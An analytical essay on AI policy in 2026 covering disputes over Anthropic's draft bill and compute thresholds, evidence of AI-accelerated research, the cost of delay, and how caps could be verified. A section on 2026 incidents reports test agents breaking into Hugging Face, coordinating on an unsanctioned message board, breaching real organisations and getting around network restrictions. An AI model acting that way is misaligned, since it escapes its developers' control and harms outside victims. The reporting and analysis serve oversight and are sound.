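Critics also object to who would do the testing. Townhall expects a new agency to take advice from nonprofits funded by Anthropic investors such as Jaan Tallinn. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks says that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, so slowing down to make them more reliable is good business. According to Freedom Bunker, in August he called the proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues.

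Townhall cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. Malone News cites Chicago's large meatpackers, who supported federal inspection, got taxpayers to fund it and saw its requirements extended to their smaller competitors. The cases differ because the airline board decided who could enter the market, whereas meat inspectors enforced hygiene rules that a newcomer could meet. Inspection may have both favoured the large packers and made meat safer. An AI law would be more like the airline case if an agency could refuse a competent newcomer permission to operate.

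Anthropic usually replies that the laws it supports exempt smaller developers. Its June 2026 policy framework would cover only developers of very large models whose AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The $10 million compliance cost in the example would therefore be less than 2 percent of AI revenue for a company covered because of its revenue, and less than 1 percent of AI research spending for one covered because of its spending. The exemption answers most of the argument about startups. Townhall calls Meta the competitor most exposed to such a law, but Meta could easily pay for audits without an exemption, since Townhall also says it made more than $60 billion in profit last year. Its main difficulty would be any rule that open-weight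 models cannot satisfy.

Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on which companies it slows. Amodei's waiting period would apply to significantly more capable models, so a company still catching up might not have to wait. The critics also disagree about Anthropic's place in the race. In September Townhall treated it as one of two dominant companies seeking protection. In December OhmyNews suggested it wanted everyone to slow down because Google was overtaking it. Both accounts could have been accurate when published, but Amodei proposed pacing on both occasions, so Anthropic's place in the race cannot fully explain his position.

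Townhall also objected that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, but his November outline would leave companies liable even when they obeyed the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company that wanted regulation to protect it from lawsuits would not ask for that.

Amodei's motives are harder to judge. By Mowshowitz's account, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, questioned them in October, citing the company's compute deals worth $500 billion, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research and a revised safety policy that dropped a commitment to stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei responded with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists fit a company that takes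 the danger seriously and also wants to win.

Anthropic's investors have a similar history. Tallinn had co-founded two organisations concerned with AI and other extreme risks by 2014, years before Anthropic existed. He was evidently worried about AI before he invested in the company, though he now also has that investment to protect.

### The 10²⁵ threshold

The most specific accusation concerns a draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. On 17 October Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). After Amodei's November essay, he wrote that the draft defines frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, although California and New York both use 10²⁶ and today's frontier models take about 10²⁷ (Hot Air, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026).

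A developer can estimate the compute used to train an ordinary language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI and xAI have not published figures for the models below, so those rows use outside estimates, and the last row uses Sacks's number.

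| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (open-weight, 2024) | About 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight, 2024) | About 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leading models, late 2026 | About 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes | Some |

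Sacks is right that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is far below the frontier, since it would cover a model from early 2023. A training run of that size is also within a startup's budget. Based on figures in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips perform about 10²² operations in a week. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $5 million, one of 10²⁶ about $54 million and one of 10²⁷ about $540 million. Real training uses the chips less efficiently, so the true costs might be two or three times as high, but a well-funded small company could still afford a run of 10²⁵.

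A threshold of 10²⁷ is too high. If leading models take about that much compute, some will fall just below it, and more would do so each year as methods improved. At the threefold annual gain in efficiency that the draft treaty cites, a training run of roughly 10²⁶ would in two years produce what takes 10²⁷ today. DeepSeek V3, which was close to the frontier in 2025, would have fallen below all three thresholds. California and New York's 10²⁶ is therefore a reasonable compromise for now, though lawmakers would have to revise it.

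Whether the draft bill threatens startups depends mainly on whether it includes the revenue and spending test from Anthropic's June framework. Baker Botts says the bill puts the framework's ideas into legal form but doesn't say whether it keeps the test. The test would let a startup train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and remain exempt until the company grew. Sacks's objection is serious if the bill leaves the test out.

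Amodei wrote on 30 November that burdening small companies "has never been our intent" and that the rules Anthropic supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. His statement described the company's policy but did not address the text of its bill, which Sacks was disputing. In October Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, had publicly answered four criticisms of the draft, but none was about the compute threshold.

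Sacks also warned that a business that fine-tunes someone else's 10²⁵ model (trains it a little further for a particular use) would "presumably" inherit all the duties of a frontier developer. Lawmakers can prevent that by setting a threshold for modifications. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a business that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

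Exempting small companies also carries a risk, because a small company could still train a dangerous model. A law could require all developers' models to be tested for dangerous abilities, but require embedded evaluators and long reports only for large companies. The government would have to pay for small developers' tests, or those developers would face fixed costs again.

### Safety advocates' complaints about the same bill

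People who want strict regulation disliked the draft too. It would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee an imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts. The bill would also override some state laws.

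*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes advocates as "viscerally angry". Mowshowitz points out that the Hugging Face attack would not have met the thresholds. He also worries that the government would depend on an evaluator chosen by the company it was investigating.

These provisions support the charge of regulatory capture better than the 10²⁵ threshold does, because they would make it hard for the government to stop Anthropic itself. Cimino replied that the harm thresholds came from California law and that Anthropic would revise its language on state powers. He also said the company was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the most lenient assessor.

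The weak blocking power has a more sympathetic explanation. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a reaction from Charlie Bullock, who thinks the bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. But he notes that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse an emergency shutdown power. Anthropic has reason to fear this. According to Reason, the administration banned exports of two Anthropic models in June, after the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

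Amodei's November outline is stricter than the October draft because it would let an agency block a model that passed a capability threshold and lacked adequate safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. Anthropic has not shown that it would accept such a power in a bill.

### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different criticism from Sacks's. Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, wants stronger regulation and thinks AI companies should neither set the pace nor shape the rules. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was at the Nasdaq exchange ahead of the company's share offering on 19 November, two months after Karpf wrote.

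Karpf concentrates on embedded evaluators. Banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works at Anthropic by invitation has no such power, and Karpf asks who would pay the evaluator. If evaluators earned a fifth of what the company's engineers earned, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If AI companies or their funders paid them well, they would depend on the industry they were checking. He compares this to the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

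Amodei has partly answered Karpf's criticism. In June he asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, so Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In November he proposed that companies be legally required to admit evaluators from the government or from private organisations it licensed. This would provide the legal force Karpf found missing, but it would not settle how evaluators are paid. Congress could set salaries high enough to keep skilled evaluators, fund them through a compulsory levy on companies, and bar evaluators for a few years from working for a company they had assessed. Some bank regulators already face such restrictions.

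Karpf's broader point about who writes the rules still holds despite these changes. Legislators need the companies' technical knowledge, because few outsiders know how frontier models are built, but they can get it through hearings and compulsory disclosure without starting from a company's draft. The October bill is an example of what can happen when they start from one. Its main author had a direct interest in how easily the government could shut down a model, and critics found the weaknesses only after the text leaked.

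### Who profits from speed

Opponents of regulation have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train models, so a cap on training compute would reduce its sales, and export controls deny it Chinese customers. Hot Air says Nvidia also owns Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that would have to comply with new rules or that rely on models subject to them. Meta would benefit from lenient treatment of open-weight models. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and his suggestion that Anthropic and OpenAI slow down voluntarily would place no limits on their competitors.

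Having a financial interest doesn't make these people wrong. Sacks's point about the 10²⁵ threshold holds whatever he has invested in, and Amodei's warnings don't become false because a law might help Anthropic. But remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Zuckerberg's 2018 admission about compliance costs is one, because it gave Congress a reason to distrust his invitation to regulate. The July letter from more than 1,000 employees is another, because many people at frontier companies hold shares that could lose value if development slowed.

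## Is AI advancing faster than it can be made safe, and what would delay cost?

Both sides of the argument over pace have money at stake, but outsiders can check some of what they claim. Supporters of pacing believe that AI is speeding up its own development, and the evidence for this has improved a great deal since the summer. They also believe that safety work is falling behind, but nobody has a comparable measure of that.

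### Measures of progress

METR tracks each AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. It grows about 17-fold in a year at the faster rate and less than fourfold at the slower one. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and Anthropic has since estimated a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth in a year.

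This measure has reached its limit just when it would be most useful. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon also fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean it can safely be left alone for two working days.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A faster pace therefore does not prove that AI is improving itself, because a new kind of model can also cause it.

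### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic says its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This forecast is weakly supported because it rests on six months of self-reported figures.

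OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to The Decoder, the company's leaders think Claude writes more than 90 percent of all the company's code, if scripts and experiments are counted.

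Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a simple model where a researcher's output is a weighted product of coding and everything else, and coding has a weight of one third, eight times the code yields only twice the research, because the cube root of eight is two.

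Employees' own estimates are higher. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. By October, employees using the company's best internal model estimated a gain of about twelvefold, twice what staff had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the chips to run it. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

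### Anthropic's estimates and METR's

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, found that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two seemed "plausible". In September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but still did not claim a doubling.

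METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher figure on 5 November. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR was not paid but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

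The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines benchmark scores. Several people have interpreted the scores differently.

| Estimated speed-up | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times or more | Opus 5.5 system card, September | Anthropic |
| 1.7 times | Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic |
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Index, including newer unreleased models | METR |
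| 1.4 times | Index, with all developers' models included | METR |
| 1.4 times | Index, allowing for a one-off jump with Mythos | Toby Ord |
| About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted | METR |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Ord, a philosopher, objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability rather than a lasting change in the speed of progress. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the part that Anthropic let it publish. This is a fair defence of METR, but it gives outsiders no further evidence to check.

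The lower result for all developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making their later growth look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that progress may be faster on tasks a computer can grade than on messier work. The index could also understate the acceleration. Rodriguez notes that scores in mathematics have not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

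METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present speed-up, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, this would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Test scores began rising faster in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code unattended for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause. The public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate.

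Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) gives his reply in full. He conceded that Anthropic's extensive redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions also meant that Anthropic, whose pace is in dispute, decided how much evidence the public would see.

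Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The day before the filing, it had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction. METR had gone a little further in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning line.

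METR's report changed the minds of people who had doubted the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risks, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong. The doubling is still an estimate for one company on one kind of task. There is strong evidence that Anthropic is moving faster, but accepting the exact figure and AI's share of it depends heavily on trusting METR.

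### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

A doubling of pace is worrying mainly if it leads to another. In July, METR published work by the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on whether AI could contribute enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating. Better AI makes research faster, but the next improvement may be harder to find, so the answer depends on which effect is stronger.

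Suppose a company takes 120 days to build a model, which then makes research 30 percent faster. If the next model needs 50 percent more work, it will take about 138 days. If it needs only 20 percent more work, it will take about 111 days, and development times will keep shrinking without extra staff or chips as long as each later model brings the same speedup and the same increase in work. Companies do add both, so it is hard to tell from outside which case applies.

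So far the evidence suggests that AI helps develop better AI, but that this feedback does not yet sustain itself. METR found that people still do the most important parts of model training and that AI mostly assists them, though interviewees described "signs of life" in fully autonomous work. METR also saw no shortage of chips, data or ideas that would slow Anthropic within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks, and it is not confident in its final view.

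### Whether safety is keeping up

No index measures how fast safety research is improving. AI assistants that speed up work on capabilities can also help researchers design tests or look for flaws in a model's behaviour. If they helped both kinds of work equally, faster progress would not by itself widen the gap between capabilities and safety. But some safety work takes a fixed amount of time, however soon the next model arrives. A company has to watch how a model behaves in use, replace insecure computers and train people to investigate incidents.

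Anthropic's threshold is a rough test of whether safety is keeping up, because the company had written down in advance which safeguards should be ready at that pace. According to Rodriguez, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. It had already told investors in October that it was delaying its next training run to protect its models better against theft, which suggests that at least this safeguard was unfinished. The summer's incidents are more direct evidence.

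### The incidents of 2026

In the most serious case, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test was scored.

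Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

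An incident is evidence of poor security if the developer left open a route it should have closed, and of a loss of control if the system did something its operators had not asked for or worked around an attempt to restrain it. Most of these cases involve some of both.

| Incident | Evidence of poor security | Evidence of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Strong: agents were not isolated, and OpenAI took a week to identify them | Strong: hundreds joined an attack that nobody ordered |
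| Anthropic's first three breaches, from April | Strong: misconfigured tests | Weaker: a model told to attack a practice target may not know it has reached a real one |
| Outside chatbot, September | Moderate: the restrictions could not hold | Moderate: the agent worked around them, with little apparent harm |

Better security would probably have prevented most of the damage. That supports the view that the problem is one of ordinary engineering, but it does not explain why the agents tried. Britain's AI Security Institute studied that question separately from security, in a simulation where no real system was within reach. The Next Web reported on 28 September that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, tested without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 percent. Astra may have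 been more willing to attack or simply better at finishing what it started, but in either case the more capable model was more dangerous with its safeguards off.

None of these agents is known to have hidden from its developer for long or to have resisted being switched off, and their behavior was a long way from an AI takeover. But they overstepped their limits while pursuing something as minor as a test score, and in July the victim noticed before the developer did. A developer that cannot reliably contain its present models has reason to doubt that it could contain much stronger ones.

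### What the companies' pauses achieved

Both companies slowed some of their work before November, so there is a little evidence about what a delay achieves. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, is training by trial and reward.

| Company and period | Length | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | About four months | Release of Mythos | Lost part of its lead, according to Amodei |
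| OpenAI, August | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Reinforcement learning meant for products | Astra reached customers from 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Riskier training environments and external cyber tests | A fourth incident disclosed in September |
| OpenAI, September | No end date announced | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra out by early December |

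OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its controls, and it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet them. The next known escape came 23 days after the company started its largest training run. The pause therefore did not solve the containment problem, though nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without it. It also did not make the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, dependable. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the model's public release because it did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests.

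OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By early December, thezvi was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, so the interruption to releases was short. OpenAI has not shown outsiders which safeguards justified resuming, so they cannot tell whether the pause ended because the problem was solved or because waiting had become too expensive.

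Anthropic held back the release of Mythos for about four months, but the pauses in training seem to have lasted only weeks, and all of them covered only part of each company's work. The training pauses suggest that a few weeks is only enough to partly repair a testing environment. They provide little evidence about whether Amodei's proposal to spend a year or two on alignment would work, because neither company stopped for that long.

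### Why a pause may fail

The simplest way for a pause to fail is for a rival to use it to get ahead. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. If a less careful company overtakes the one that paused, the world may get a worse model at about the same time.

If companies pause training of frontier models but chipmakers keep producing and researchers keep publishing, the first model after the pause can also be much better than the last one before it. The draft treaty cites a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a company that doubled its stock of chips during a one-year pause could then train as though it had six times the compute. Developers would skip the intermediate models and lose the chance to discover new problems while they were still small.

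This objection is strongest against a short pause that covers only training. A waiting period that keeps new models out of capability research also slows the discovery of better methods, so less progress accumulates during the wait. Even if development then returned immediately to its old path, it would not normally get further than it would have without the delay. The world would still have had the extra year, though this helps only if somebody used it.

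Safety researchers might also find a pause less useful than they hope. Without new frontier models, they could study only current ones, whose faults may differ from those of later models. This matters little for securing computers or training inspectors but more for alignment research, and it is one reason supporters of pacing prefer slowing development to stopping it.

### What delay would cost

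People who are ill now have the most to lose from delay. If AI would speed up the discovery of treatments, some patients will die waiting for them. A year's delay in AI could mean that cures arrive a year later if good drug candidates are scarce, but it would cause few deaths if hospitals and regulators already have more candidates than they can test. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models, since most proposals to pace AI development restrict only new ones.

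Delay would also postpone any economic gains from AI, and even a modest gain of one percent of world output would be worth more than a trillion dollars a year. A company that delayed would also lose some of its place in the market. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The United States would lose part of its lead over China, which Trump puts at a year.

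A simple sum puts the medical cost beside the danger. Suppose a year's delay means that 3 million people die whom AI would have saved, which is about one in twenty of all deaths in a year. Suppose also that the delay lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive today. In expected lives, the two are equal when

cut in risk = 3 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0375 percent,

or about 0.04 percentage points. A delay that cut the risk from 5 percent to 4.9 would more than repay its cost. The figure of 3 million is only an illustration, and the answer moves with it and with the other assumptions.

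| Assumption changed | Cut in risk needed to break even, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04 |
| Delay costs 300,000 lives | 0.004 |
| Delay costs 30 million lives | 0.4 |
| Delay lasts five years, at 3 million lives a year | 0.2 |
| Delay lasts 126 days, as Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day waiting period | 0.01 |
| Disaster kills one person in ten | 0.4 |
| Each life saved by medicine gains 10 years; each life lost in the disaster loses 40 | 0.009 |
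| 72 billion people not yet born also count | 0.004 |

The calculation also assumes that the delay would lower the risk. If the delay had only a one-in-ten chance of working, it would have to lower the risk ten times as much when it did work, by about 0.4 points.

Much of the dispute over whether delay is worthwhile comes from disagreement about the size of the risk. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent. For someone who agrees with him, a year's delay would need to remove less than half a percent of that danger to break even, so the medical toll hardly affects the decision. For someone who thinks the whole risk is one in 10,000, a year's delay could not be worth a medical toll of 3 million lives, because removing the danger completely would save only an expected 800,000.

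The answer reverses if delay raises the risk of extinction. Suppose that a year of extra safety work removes 0.2 percentage points of risk, but a less careful developer takes the lead in the meantime and adds 0.3. The net increase of 0.1 points would mean 8 million more deaths in expectation, on top of the 3 million people whom better medicine would have saved. Someone who fears extinction can therefore oppose a delay that binds only the careful developers but support one that also binds their rivals.

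## Could a limit on AI development be verified?

A government that slows its own companies will want evidence that its rivals have slowed theirs. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither government will slow down if it can't tell whether the other is cheating.

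Detection also has to come early enough to stop a forbidden training run. A country that learns of the run only after the model is finished may already have lost its lead. But detection doesn't have to be perfect. Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 1988 that no treaty offers 100 percent verification, but that the checks in the new missile treaty with Moscow were good enough.

Verification must also avoid exposing too many secrets. An inspector who counts chips at a military data centre also learns its location and size, which would help an attacker. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security services protected him.

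Verifiers would check up to four things: where the AI chips are, what they are computing, what research is under way, and how a finished model behaves. In each case it is much easier to confirm what a government has declared than to show that it has hidden nothing. A country can open every known data centre to inspectors and still be unable to prove that it has no others.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

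Take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and suppose that training uses 40 percent of its capacity. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chip performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Dividing the total computation in a training run by the amount one chip can do during the run gives the number of chips needed. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts of power, and they consider satellites reliable only for sites above that size.

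| Training run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | About 3 | 3 kilowatts | No |
| 10²⁴ | About 320 | 0.3 megawatts | No |
| 10²⁵ | About 3,200 | 3 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | About 32,000 | 32 megawatts | Usually |
| 10²⁷ | About 320,000 | 320 megawatts | Very likely |

The strictest caps are the hardest to verify because breaking them takes the fewest chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which cap training at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A violator would need a thousand times as many chips to break the loosest cap as to break the strictest in the same time. Training for longer also reduces the number of chips needed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year needs only about 7,900, a cluster too small to detect reliably by satellite.

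Better training methods make the search harder every year. At the threefold annual gain in efficiency that the draft treaty cites, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take about 10,700 in a year, 3,600 in two years and 400 in four. The site would drop below the satellite limit after little more than a year, and faster chips would shrink it further.

If governments left the cap at 10²⁶, a permitted run after four years would produce what takes about 8 × 10²⁷ today. They could instead lower the cap to a third of its level each year, reaching about 10²⁴ after four years, but they would then have to look for ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the other parts of verification did. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would keep working longer, since inspectors can do both chip by chip.

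### Finding the chips

A treaty organisation would register each new AI chip at the factory, follow it through packaging and sale, and confirm that it had reached a monitored data centre. This is practical because few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking would work for new chips today, and that governments could halt production if it failed. They do not expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years.

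American export controls provide some of the groundwork for verifying a limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers ways for officials to check where exported chips are, who has them and what they are for.

Registration is weaker for chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners. It matched only 15 percent of the total to particular facilities, because it had looked only at large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips performed like the one in the example, they could carry out three runs of 10²⁷ at once. They are probably scattered among many owners, so a million is the upper limit for the largest hidden cluster, not its likely size. Governments that can demand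 sales records should be able to trace more chips than a research group working from public sources.

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit on a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Satellites are a mature technology and need no permission from the country they observe, but they cannot show what the chips are doing.

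Electricity records have a similar limit. According to a 2023 estimate, there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check. But a site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those, so its electricity use would not make it stand out.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can visit it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft ban treaty was written, suggests in its *Summary* (2026) of its verification research that inspectors could count the chips, look for tampering and audit security, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty. Governments have decades of experience with such visits. Inspections would reveal missing or altered chips, but a chip training a forbidden model looks the same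 from outside as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors can be most certain that no forbidden training is happening when the chips are switched off, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the fallback whenever other methods leave too much doubt.

A power meter can help distinguish AI training from other work. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange their results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator was not trying to hide the training, five minutes of readings were enough to identify at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a site doing only permitted work would set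 off about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for a repeated signal.

These results come from simulated data, and a real data centre may be noisier. Other machines with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm. The meter would be most useful at a site whose owner had promised to do no training, because it cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

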